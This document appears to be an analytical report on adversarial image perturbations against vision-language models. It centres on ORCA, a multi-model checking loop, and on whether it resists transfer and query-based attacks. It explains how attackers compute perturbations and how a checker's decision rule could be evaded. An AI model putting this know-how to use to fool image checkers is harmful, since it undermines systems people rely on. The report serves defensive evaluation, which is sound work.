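# Can checking an image model's answers with other models resist adversarial images, without adversarial training or access to the model?

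## The question, the attack and who has access to what

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. Two research groups independently found a way to compute such changes in 2013, according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, are also vulnerable. Most defences retrain the model. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers during use by asking other, separately trained models questions about the same image.

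A photograph shows a cat on a sofa and no dog. An attacker shifts each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3 per cent of the range. A person still sees a cat, but a vision-language model, asked whether there is a dog in the image, answers yes. Someone then gives the same image to an object detector, a model trained to find and label objects. If the detector finds no dog, the two answers conflict, and choosing between them requires a rule.

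The first half of this story is easy to bring about. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, a model whose weights anyone can download, with 469 pairs of photographs. Each pair had a source picture and a target whose main subject they wanted the model to report instead. With changes of up to 8 steps, the model confirmed the target object in 98.3 per cent of pairs. In 64.4 per cent the replacement was complete: the model also named the target as the main object and denied that the original one was there. At 4 steps the figures were 80.6 and 38.2 per cent. (Another language model did the marking, and nobody compared its marks with human ones.)

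Their experiment did not test the second half. They computed every perturbation for the one model under attack and never tried the altered images on a different one, so it remains unknown whether a detector would have caught the false dog.

In the story, the vision-language model is the protected model, whose answer needs checking, and the detector is a checker. The two models and the rule that combines their answers form a checking procedure. ORCA, a loop built to catch hallucinated objects, is one such procedure.

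### How an attacker computes the change

Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation added to it, and ε the budget, which is the most any pixel value may change, up or down. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible within this budget, usually written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "dog".

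An attacker who has the model's weights can do the search mechanically. The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. A vision-language model converts patches of the image into vectors, which its language part processes much as it does words. Zhang and colleagues optimised these vectors instead of the error, and enforced the budget slightly differently. They altered the cat picture until each vector resembled the one at the same position in the dog picture. The language part receives nothing else from the image, so it describes a dog however the question is worded.

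Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a budget of 8/255 as the most common setting in the field. This convention is narrow. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. NIST cites a commercial phishing-page detector that attackers evaded by cropping, masking and blurring.

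In a transfer attack, an attacker without the target model's weights computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights they have, then uses it on the target. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP, a public model that scores how well an image matches a text, as a surrogate against several larger vision-language models.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts an attack as adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is completely specified and uses that knowledge. Against a checking procedure, the attacker looks for one image that misleads the protected model and also gets past the checkers and the rule. The procedure should not rely on secrecy, because Carlini and colleagues apply a principle from cryptography that a defender may hide a key but should assume the attacker knows the method. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published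 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the inventors of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

### Two kinds of access

"Black-box" is ambiguous in this literature because it can describe the attacker or the defender. Zhao and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot see inside the model. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, apply it to a defender with the same limitation. A company that offers image recognition online holds the weights, but its customer, who may also want protection, can only send images and read the results. The word also covers two kinds of attacker. NIST means one who can query the model, while *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) assumes one who never sees any of the target's outputs.

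It is safer to ask who has which kind of access to which model. Someone with query access can send a model inputs and see its outputs, while someone with white-box access has the model's weights and so can compute its gradients.

| Level of access | Defender, to the protected model | Attacker, to the protected model | Attacker, to the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No answer to check | Computes the perturbation on a surrogate and relies on transfer | The checkers receive a perturbation meant for some other model |
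| Queries | Enough to run a checking procedure | Estimates gradients from the answers | Searches for an image on which the checkers err too |
| Gradients | Could retrain the model | Computes the perturbation directly | Optimises against model and checkers together |

The defender this report considers is in the middle row of the table. The attacker can be in any row, and in different rows for different models. For example, a firm that rents Qwen3-VL from a hosting service can only query it, while anyone who wants to attack the firm can download the same weights and so know the protected model better than the firm does. The attacker may still know nothing about the detector behind the model. A test under that condition does not cover the bottom right-hand cell of the table, even if the checkers do well.

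Being able to query a model helps an attacker considerably. Zhao and colleagues sent a model many copies of an image with random noise added, measured how far each answer moved towards the target text, and estimated a gradient from the differences, using a hundred queries for each estimate. On LLaVA, an open vision-language model, transfer alone raised the similarity between the model's answers and the target text only from 0.388 to 0.400, while adding queries raised it to 0.542. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) mounted a targeted attack on Google's commercial vision service using only queries. So if a checking procedure is open to anyone, attackers can probe it too, even if it returns only the final verdict.

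### Adversarial training, and why a renter cannot use it

Adversarial training is the standard defence. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model, adds the perturbed images to the training data with their correct labels, and updates the weights so that the model classifies them correctly. NIST lists it as one of only three classes of defence that have remained effective. The others are randomised smoothing and formal verification.

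Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) compare versions of CLIP under attacks with a budget of 1/255. On a test set of food photographs, the original model scores 83.9 per cent on clean images and 0.7 per cent under attack. After TeCoA, an early method of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP, it scores 30.0 and 13.9. The trade-off is better on pets, where the clean score falls from 87.4 to 62.1 and the score under attack rises from 1.0 to 38.4. Adversarial training also takes more computing time, because every training step includes an attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports about ten hours on one A100 processor for a mid-sized CLIP and about six days on four of them for a larger one.

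How much accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the method, and the loss may be shrinking. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), plain adversarial training lowered the clean scores of two place-recognition models by 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes over the data, while the paper's gentler procedure lowered them by 2.2 and 1.4. Plain training eventually reached higher robustness, but with roughly three times the loss in clean accuracy.

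None of this helps someone who rents a model through an interface. A renter could produce perturbed images, by transfer or by queries, but cannot update the model's weights. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) hardens LLaVA by changing the vision encoder (the component that turns pixels into vectors), which a renter cannot access. The provider could do the training but, as Salman and colleagues point out, may not want to maintain and validate two versions of the same service.

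Several methods work at the moment of use, but most still need access to the model's internals. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) leave CLIP's weights frozen and counter the attack by altering the incoming image. They first add random noise and measure how far the image's internal vector moves. If it moves unusually little, which they found to be typical of attacked images, they take two gradient steps that push the vector away from where the attacker put it. The method needs no training, but it has to read CLIP's internal vectors and compute gradients through its encoder, which it can't do through an interface that returns only text.

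R-TPT and TAPT, also in Fu and Zhang's survey, tune the model's prompts for each test image. Here a prompt is a set of numbers fed into the model with the image, and the method adjusts it by gradient until the model's predictions become more confident. This differs from rewording a question, which any user can do. Other methods in the survey correct the image's internal vector directly, so they must be able to read and replace it. Fu and Zhang accurately class that last group, and the counterattack, as "training-free", but a training-free method can still need access to the model.

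### Three claims that share the word "robust"

Attacked accuracy is the share of correct answers on perturbed images. The drop is accuracy on clean images minus attacked accuracy. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the answer. People call a system robust based on any one of these, although the three are far from equivalent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model alone answers 60 per cent of questions correctly on clean images and 55 per cent on perturbed ones. A checked system scores 90 and 75. The checked system has the better attacked accuracy, by 20 points. It also has three times the drop, 15 points against 5. The arithmetic is

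gain under attack = gain on clean images − increase in the drop,

which comes to 30 − 10 = 20. The checkers corrected a great many ordinary mistakes, and enough of that benefit survived the attack to leave the system ahead. Someone who has to process altered images should still prefer 75 to 55. As evidence that checking counters the perturbation itself, though, these figures are poor, because the perturbation did more damage to the checked system than to the model alone.

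Real results show the same pattern. On the food photographs in Fu and Zhang's comparison, the counterattack method's accuracy drops 24.4 points, from 82.2 per cent on clean images to 57.8 per cent on attacked ones. TeCoA's accuracy drops 16.1 points, from 30.0 to 13.9 per cent. The counterattack method has the larger drop but classifies about four times as many attacked images correctly. On a test of aircraft types, TeCoA loses only 2.8 points because its clean accuracy is just 5.3 per cent. Results therefore need to include both clean and attacked accuracy, for the protected model alone and for the whole procedure.

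Attacked accuracy measures how well a model does against the particular attacks tried. It is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may lower it. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the true worst case over all perturbations within the budget is usually intractable to compute. A robustness certificate, by contrast, guarantees that the model's answer stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that nobody has thought of. That answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover larger perturbations.

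Robustness is emergent when it appears in a system built for another purpose, such as reducing hallucinations. This meaning does not depend on the system's size, although in writing about language models "emergent" often describes abilities that appear as models grow. Because nobody designed the robustness, there is no reason to expect that anyone has tested it against an adaptive attack.

Robustness is partial when a defence has no certificate and its accuracy under attack is above the unprotected model's under the same attack but below clean accuracy. For example, *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that perturbations computed against only one version of CLIP, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, left other versions with at least 75 per cent of their clean accuracy.

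## ORCA: a checking loop built against hallucination, and how it fared under attack

Vision-language models make mistakes on ordinary photographs as well as on altered ones. One common mistake, called object hallucination, is to report an object that is not there. The hallucinated objects tend to be plausible. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that in pictures of dining tables, more than half of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with one.

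*ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) describes a checking procedure built to catch such mistakes. The team then tested it on adversarial images without adding any defence. Accuracy under attack rose by 20 to 37 points for two of the three models it protected, but barely changed for the third, which was the best to begin with. All ORCA figures below come from the team's own tests.

ORCA borrows from two earlier methods. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) passes a model's finished answer through a fixed series of other models. A language model picks out the objects mentioned in the answer and writes questions about them, an object detector counts the objects, and a separate question-answering model supplies colours, positions and actions. The language model then rewrites the answer to fit what the others found.

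Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Closed Loop*, do without a second vision model. Their method, LogicCheckGPT, asks the protected model to describe an object it has reported, then turns each detail into a question that leaves out the object's name. If the model has reported an apple and called it red, the next question is which objects in the image are red. The object's score is the share of these questions that lead back to it:

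S(o) = (answers that name o) / (questions asked about o's details).

The method treats the object as a hallucination if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Wu and colleagues reason that a model takes the details of an invented object from something else in the picture, or makes them up, so the answer to the return question tends to be something other than that object.

### One question through the loop

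ORCA, short for Observe–Reason–Critique–Act, combines Woodpecker's outside checkers with LogicCheckGPT's questions, but uses the questions only when the models' answers conflict. Its three checkers are DETR, an object detector with 42 million parameters; PaliGemma, a small vision-language model with 3 billion; and BLIP, a model with 385 million that writes captions and answers questions about images.

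A language model that the paper calls the agent runs the procedure. It is an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that can process images, but Yu and colleagues give it only the other models' text reports about the picture. A perturbation therefore cannot mislead the agent directly, although a false report can.

In the paper's worked example, the question is whether there is a person in a photograph with a frisbee. The agent collects the first evidence once per image, by having the protected model write a caption and DETR list the objects it detects.

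The agent then gives a separate verdict on each report. For a caption, the verdict is yes if it mentions the object, or a synonym or narrower term for it, unclear if it omits the object but the scene suggests it, and no otherwise. In the example, DETR detects no person, while the caption leaves it unclear whether a person threw the frisbee.

Next comes the consistency check, which uses fixed rules. The paper prints one of them as an example:

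| DETR | Caption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anything | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes or unclear | Unclear, so the loop starts |

Yu and colleagues give DETR's "yes" this weight because they consider detectors less likely to report objects that aren't there. They do not discuss the rule's consequence for security. If a perturbation makes DETR detect a nonexistent dog, the answer is yes and no further questions follow. If a perturbation hides a real dog from both DETR and the captioning model, the answer is no, again without further questions.

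On disagreement the agent turns to attributes. It asks the protected model to describe the person and gets, for instance, a brown shirt. It removes the word "person" and asks the models which objects in the image are wearing a brown shirt. With N such questions and M models, a round can produce up to M × N answers. (DETR takes an image and no question, so presumably these answers come from the other models. The paper does not explain this.)

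The details in these questions come from the protected model, which is the model an attacker is most likely to have misled. If the image makes it report a dog that is not there, it will probably describe the dog's coat as well. The check can still work if the other models do not answer "a dog" when the agent asks them what is brown and furry.

The agent judges the new answers as it judged the first ones. If they agree, it stops; otherwise it starts another round, up to three in total. After the third round, it decides by reviewing the stored record of all questions, answers and verdicts. For captions rather than yes-or-no questions, ORCA collects captions from three models, lists the objects that recur in them, and puts each object through the same loop.

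### The questions and the pictures

Most of the evidence comes from POPE, the test that Li and colleagues devised. The model must say whether a named object is in a photograph. The right answer is yes for half of the questions, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The photographs and labels come from COCO, a large public collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of object.

POPE's three subsets differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, by how common they are in the whole collection, or by how often they appear alongside what is in the picture. Li and colleagues named the last subset "adversarial", although it involves no perturbation. Yu and colleagues rename it "concurrence" and use 300 questions per subset, a tenth of the original number.

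Some of POPE's labels are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found errors spread unevenly over the subsets. Correcting them changed the ranking of several models. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a faster way for models to inspect images, and the original labels marked 234 of its quick answers as wrong. The corrected labels made 137 of those answers right and removed 41 of the questions as ambiguous. ORCA gets about 7 per cent of POPE's clean questions wrong, and some of those errors may be due to incorrect labels.

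For captions, Yu and colleagues used *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 1,004 images with hand-made lists of the visible objects. They tried only 50 of these images because the attacks take a lot of computing.

### Two attacks computed elsewhere

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attack ImageBind, a model that turns images, text and sound into vectors in one shared space. In that space a picture of a dog should lie close to the word "dog" and to the sound of barking. The attacker picks a target y, such as a text, and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

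1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y)),

where θ stands for ImageBind's encoders and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The search uses projected gradient descent. On classification tasks that use ImageBind's own vectors, the attack succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

The other attack is AttackVLM, from Zhao and colleagues. The attacker chooses a sentence for the victim model to produce and uses a public image generator to make a picture of it. The attacker then alters the clean image until a surrogate model's vector for it resembles the vector for the generated picture. Finally, the attacker refines the perturbation by repeatedly querying the victim model, as described above for LLaVA.

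Yu and colleagues call Adversarial Illusions a white-box attack and AttackVLM a query-based one. These labels apply to the surrogates they name, ImageBind and UniDiffuser respectively. Against ORCA's protected models and checkers, both are transfer attacks. The description of AttackVLM is a little unclear, because Zhao and colleagues treated UniDiffuser as a victim and computed their first perturbations on encoders such as CLIP and BLIP. Perhaps Yu and colleagues started from one of those encoders and refined the perturbations against UniDiffuser. If the encoder was BLIP, they attacked one of their own checkers directly.

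BLIP is easy to attack. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison of six models, transfer alone raised the similarity between BLIP's answers and the attacker's text from 0.450 to 0.755, the largest increase of the six. For MiniGPT-4, one of the models ORCA protects, the similarity rose from 0.417 to 0.522.

The ORCA paper gives the budgets as 16/225 for Adversarial Illusions and 8/225 for AttackVLM. These are probably misprints for 16/255 and 8/255. If so, the Adversarial Illusions attack had twice the usual budget of 8/255.

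### Accuracy with and without ORCA

The table gives accuracy on POPE in per cent, averaged over the three subsets, and the drop from clean to attacked images in points.

| Protected model | Set-up | Clean | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM | Drop, Adversarial Illusions | Drop, AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | Alone | 52.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl | With ORCA | 92.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
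| MiniGPT-4 | Alone | 72.3 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | With ORCA | 93.0 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Alone | 87.3 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | With ORCA | 93.0 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

ORCA is clearly worth using when mPLUG-Owl or MiniGPT-4 has to process altered images. With Qwen-VL-Chat, it produced only 3 more correct answers out of 900 under Adversarial Illusions, a gain of 0.3 points, and 6 more under AttackVLM. On the concurrence subset under Adversarial Illusions, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 79.7 per cent without ORCA and 77.0 per cent with it.

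The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 20.11 points "under adversarial perturbations", but the tables reproduce this number only if the average includes clean images. Across the three protected models, the mean gain is 22.2 points on clean images, 19.0 under Adversarial Illusions and 19.1 under AttackVLM. All nine gains average 20.11, while the six under attack average 19.1, a difference of only a point. More importantly, ORCA helps somewhat less under attack than on clean images.

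Under attack, accuracy also falls further with ORCA than without it in five of the six comparisons. The exception is MiniGPT-4 under Adversarial Illusions, where accuracy falls 8.4 points with ORCA and 10.0 without. The comparison is unfair to ORCA for mPLUG-Owl, which starts at chance and so has almost no accuracy to lose. The model answered yes to 881 of the 900 clean questions and to 896 of them under Adversarial Illusions. Li and colleagues had already found that it answers yes to between 96 and 99 per cent of POPE's questions, whatever the picture.

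One could instead measure how much of its margin above chance each system keeps under attack. Under Adversarial Illusions, MiniGPT-4 keeps 55 per cent of that margin alone and 80 per cent with ORCA, which is the most favourable result for ORCA in the data. Qwen-VL-Chat keeps more alone (79 per cent) than with ORCA (69 per cent).

Samples of this size limit what anyone can conclude. For a single subset of 300 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is

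1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/300),

or about 4.5 points either way at an accuracy of 80 per cent and 2.9 points at 93. If all 900 questions were independent, the margin at 80 per cent would shrink to 2.6. They are probably not independent. POPE asks six questions about each picture, and the subsets seem to repeat the questions about objects that are present, since Qwen-VL-Chat got exactly 129 of those 150 questions right in each clean subset. The gains for mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4 are far too large to be chance. Qwen-VL-Chat's gains under attack are indistinguishable from zero, and the 5-point difference between its drops with and without ORCA is at the edge of what such a test can detect.

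### Missed objects and false ones

An accuracy figure combines two opposite errors, overlooking a real object and accepting a false one. The paper's tables contain enough to separate them, because they also give F1, a score that counts both kinds. If T is the number of correct yes answers and E the number of errors,

F1 = 2T / (2T + E).

Accuracy gives E, and F1 then gives T. Take Qwen-VL-Chat alone on the random subset under Adversarial Illusions. An accuracy of 79.67 per cent means 61 errors in 300 questions, and an F1 of 76.45 per cent then means 99 correct yes answers. On POPE's even split 150 objects were present, so the model missed 51 and accepted 10 false ones. The same calculation for all three subsets together gives these counts, each out of 450:

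| Protected model | Set-up | Missed, clean | Missed, Adversarial Illusions | False, clean | False, Adversarial Illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | Alone | 0 | 0 | 431 | 446 |
| mPLUG-Owl | With ORCA | 47 | 104 | 22 | 31 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Alone | 73 | 27 | 176 | 312 |
| MiniGPT-4 | With ORCA | 48 | 109 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Alone | 63 | 154 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | With ORCA | 55 | 170 | 8 | 12 |

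With ORCA, false objects stay rare even under attack. The clearest case is MiniGPT-4, which the attack pushes towards answering yes to nearly everything. ORCA cuts its false objects from 312 to 30. But the attack makes the checked systems miss more objects, doubling the number with mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4 and tripling it with Qwen-VL-Chat. With Qwen-VL-Chat, ORCA removed 19 false objects but added 16 missed ones, for a net gain of 3 questions.

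Yu and colleagues chose Adversarial Illusions as an attack that plants objects, but it may well also make real objects drop out of the captions, because a perturbation that moves an image's vector towards a new description also moves it away from the old one. ORCA's rule makes this worse, because when DETR finds nothing and the caption mentions nothing, the agent answers no and asks no further questions.

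Woodpecker has a similar bias on ordinary photographs. mPLUG-Owl alone recognised 94.7 per cent of the objects present in the random subset. After Woodpecker's corrections this fell to 78.0 per cent, even though overall accuracy rose from 62.0 to 86.3 per cent. Outside checkers are good at removing invented objects, but they also remove some real ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use; for a system that looks for weapons in luggage scans, missing an object is worse than inventing one.

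The low count of false objects on POPE under attack is encouraging, but it does not directly test planted objects such as the false dog on the sofa. Yu and colleagues do not name the objects they planted or say whether any question was about them. POPE chooses its absent objects at random, by how common they are, or by how often they appear with the objects in the image, so most of its questions would not be about a planted dog.

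### Captions, and two ways of cleaning the image

ORCA also reduces invented objects on AMBER's 50 images. The simplest measure, Hal, is the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture. On clean images, ORCA lowers it from 84 to 26 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and from 40 to 8 per cent for Qwen-VL-Chat. The improvement is smaller under Adversarial Illusions, from 74 to 38 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and from 34 to 24 per cent for Qwen-VL-Chat. Under AttackVLM, most of the improvement remains for Qwen-VL-Chat, whose rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent. With only 50 captions, a figure of 40 per cent has a margin of error of nearly 14 points either way.

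Hal, the share of captions with invented objects, was mostly slightly lower on attacked images than on clean ones when the models ran without ORCA. It fell in five of the six comparisons and rose only for mPLUG-Owl under AttackVLM, from 82 to 84 per cent. The attacks probably didn't make the models more truthful. A model that describes less also has fewer chances to be wrong. AMBER measures how much a caption describes with Cover, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. Wang and colleagues included it because a good caption should avoid inventions without leaving out much of the scene. In their own results, MiniGPT-4 mentioned 63 per cent of the objects and had a Hal score of 65 per cent, while LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 51 per cent and had a Hal score of 36 per cent.

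Yu and colleagues don't report Cover because, they say, they designed ORCA to suppress hallucinations, not to find as many objects as possible. But ORCA misses many real objects in attacked POPE images, so Cover would have been the most useful measure. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement in captions comes from mentioning fewer objects.

The team also tried cleaning the attacked images before passing them to any model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which contains much of a perturbation, and feature squeezing rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Both helped ORCA with MiniGPT-4, reducing the share of captions with an invented object from 38 per cent to 24 and 22 per cent respectively. Results with other models were mixed. Squeezing made ORCA's captions slightly worse with Qwen-VL-Chat. With mPLUG-Owl and compression, 20.7 per cent of the objects in ORCA's captions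 were false, against 18.5 per cent for mPLUG-Owl alone. The paper's summary omits that loss, reporting gains of 1.2 to 48 points over the protected models in this test.

### Resistance to the attack, or better models

Yu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the loop. Their models have different architectures, so a perturbation that misleads one may not mislead another, and their disagreement triggers further questions. Another possible explanation for most of the results is that DETR, PaliGemma and BLIP are better than mPLUG-Owl at deciding whether an object such as a chair is in a photograph, with or without a perturbation. ORCA would then do well under attack because it has in effect replaced a weak model with better ones.

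ORCA's scores on clean images probably come from its checkers, because models that perform very differently alone score almost the same with it. The three protected models start up to 35 points apart on POPE and finish within 0.7 points with ORCA. On the object-existence part of MME, another yes-or-no test, they score 63.3, 66.7 and 91.7 per cent alone, and all score 93.3 per cent with ORCA. Woodpecker shows the same convergence. Four models scored between 54.7 and 86.0 per cent on the random subset before correction, and between 85.3 and 87.7 per cent after it.

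DETR may also have an advantage on this test, because its standard release was trained on COCO, the dataset that supplies POPE's photographs and answers. Yu and colleagues do not state which version they used.

Replacement is not the whole explanation, though, at least for mPLUG-Owl. LogicCheckGPT raised that model's accuracy on POPE from 51–55 per cent to 82–91 per cent without using another vision model. So mPLUG-Owl must extract much from the image that its habitual "yes" answers do not reflect. Li and colleagues' figures support this. About 15 per cent of the objects mentioned in its short captions were not in the image, which is poor but far better than chance. ORCA asks the protected model for a caption, whereas the baseline asks it a yes-or-no question, and that change alone may account for some of the 40-point gain on clean images. Wu and colleagues did not test LogicCheckGPT on adversarial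 images, so it is unknown whether such questioning also helps under attack.

Qwen-VL-Chat is the most informative of the three because it is nearly as good as the checked system on clean images. If the loop counteracted the perturbation, ORCA's 5.7-point lead should hold or grow under attack, but it falls to less than one point under either attack. This fits the replacement account better, since replacing an already good model should help little.

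Neither account neatly explains why, under both attacks, ORCA scores lowest when it protects the strongest model, Qwen-VL-Chat. Under Adversarial Illusions, it scores 79.8 per cent with Qwen-VL-Chat, against 85.0 with mPLUG-Owl. If the checkers alone determined the answers, the scores should match, as they do on clean images. Perhaps Qwen-VL-Chat's captions of attacked images leave out real objects that DETR also misses, and this agreement ends the check too early, while mPLUG-Owl's wordier captions keep it going. The paper gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

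The paper lacks two simple controls that would help show whether ORCA's robustness comes from its questioning loop or just from its checkers. The first is the score of each checker alone on the same attacked images, especially DETR's, because its "yes" can be final. If DETR alone reached 85 per cent under Adversarial Illusions, that could explain ORCA's result with mPLUG-Owl without the loop. The second is a plain majority vote among the four vision models, without attribute questions or further rounds. If the vote and every single checker fell to, say, 75 per cent while ORCA stayed at 85, the questioning would explain the difference. Both controls should take little extra computation, since ORCA already runs these models on these images and stores their answers.

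The loop is slow, which makes it more important to compare it with a vote. Yu and colleagues report that ORCA takes about 33 times as long as the protected model alone on POPE. They had not optimised it, and they consider the delay acceptable in fields such as medical diagnosis and remote sensing. They also describe a failure that more rounds cannot fix, in which several models confidently agree on a wrong answer. The loop starts only when the models disagree, so it does not catch an error they share. How often this happens depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

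The team concede that their attacks may not be the strongest possible against ORCA, but they regard the test as severe because perturbations that transfer between models can mislead the protected model and the checkers at once. This holds only as far as the perturbations do transfer. The team did not design them to mislead DETR or PaliGemma, or to get past the agent's rules, as an attacker who knew about ORCA would try to do. The paper does not report how often the attacked images misled each checker, so ORCA may have withstood an attack on all four vision models or, in many cases, on only one.

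## When a perturbation made for one model fools another

An attacker can mislead a checker without knowing it exists, because the checker receives the same altered image that the attacker made for the protected model or a surrogate. Whether the checker also errs depends on how much it relies on the same fine details as the model the attacker used. Researchers can work this out exactly for very simple models, and the same reasoning explains much of what they measure on large ones.

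### Two linear models

Suppose a surrogate reports a dog in a picture when the score w · x + b is positive, where x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, whatever the picture shows. To make the surrogate report a dog that isn't there, within the budget ε, the attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every other one by ε.

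The checker works in the same way but has different weights, v, so the perturbation changes its score by v · δ. Suppose both models take 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the surrogate's score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 3.1. Changing a pixel raises the checker's score if the pixel's weight has the same sign in both models, and lowers it otherwise. If the signs agree for 60 per cent of the pixels, the 6,000 increases and 4,000 decreases raise the checker's score by about 0.6. If they agree for only half, its score doesn't change.

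With weights of equal size, the share of the shift that carries over is the cosine of the angle θ between the two weight vectors:

(v · δ) / (w · δ) = cos θ.

At 60 per cent agreement the cosine is 0.2 and the angle is about 78 degrees, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. But if the perturbation raises a checker's score by 0.6, from −0.5 to 0.1, the checker's output changes to "dog". The effects of thousands of small pixel changes add up, so two models can make the same error even if they are only slightly similar. A checker that starts at −1 rises only to −0.4, and its output remains "not dog". Whether the perturbation fools a checker therefore depends on the angle, the checker's confidence on the clean image and its sensitivity to small pixel changes.

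Neural networks are not linear, but a small perturbation changes their error in a roughly linear way:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x).

Here L is the checker's error, and its gradient ∇L replaces the weights. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* starts from this approximation. A perturbation transfers when it also raises the target's error, which depends on how closely the two models' gradients align. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, and a long search can overfit the perturbation to quirks that only the surrogate has.

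### Why separately trained models have similar gradients

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed photographs until a classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled the photographs with those classes, so that the labels looked wrong to people. A new model trained only on these photographs still recognised ordinary, correctly labelled ones far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with the classes but that people do not notice, which the paper calls non-robust features. Models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, and a perturbation that changes these features misleads the models that learned them.

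In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) related transfer to properties of the models instead of the data: the alignment of their gradients, the target's sensitivity, and the surrogate's complexity. The first two correspond to the angle and the size of the weights in the linear example. Simpler surrogates tended to produce perturbations that transferred better, presumably because their gradients depend more on broad trends in the data and less on random quirks of training.

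These explanations are well known and compatible with each other, but the evidence for them is fairly narrow. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer and the experiments behind each. Five were tested only against undefended models, and the evidence for two comes from images of handwritten digits.

An experiment in the paper on surrogate-specific bias cited above shows that part of a perturbation has little to do with the picture. The surrogate was a version of CLIP built as a transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The researchers computed some perturbations on real photographs and others on random noise or on the average of all images in the dataset, neither of which shows anything recognisable. They then added each perturbation to real photographs. The perturbations computed on noise or on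 the average image still misled the surrogate, but were much less effective against ALBEF and TCL, two vision-language models from other families. They transferred better to a second version of CLIP.

That second CLIP is a convolutional network, an older type that scans an image with small filters. The two CLIP models therefore differ in architecture, so the perturbation's effect probably carried over because of how they were trained. A checker with a different architecture can still have learned the same fragile patterns as the model it checks.

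### The image encoder as a shared part

Most vision-language models combine a ready-made image encoder with a language model. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), the combined model inherits its encoder's weaknesses, so perturbations made for ordinary image classifiers can mislead it too. Models from different groups, with different language models, may still share an encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, for example, both encode images with the same version of CLIP.

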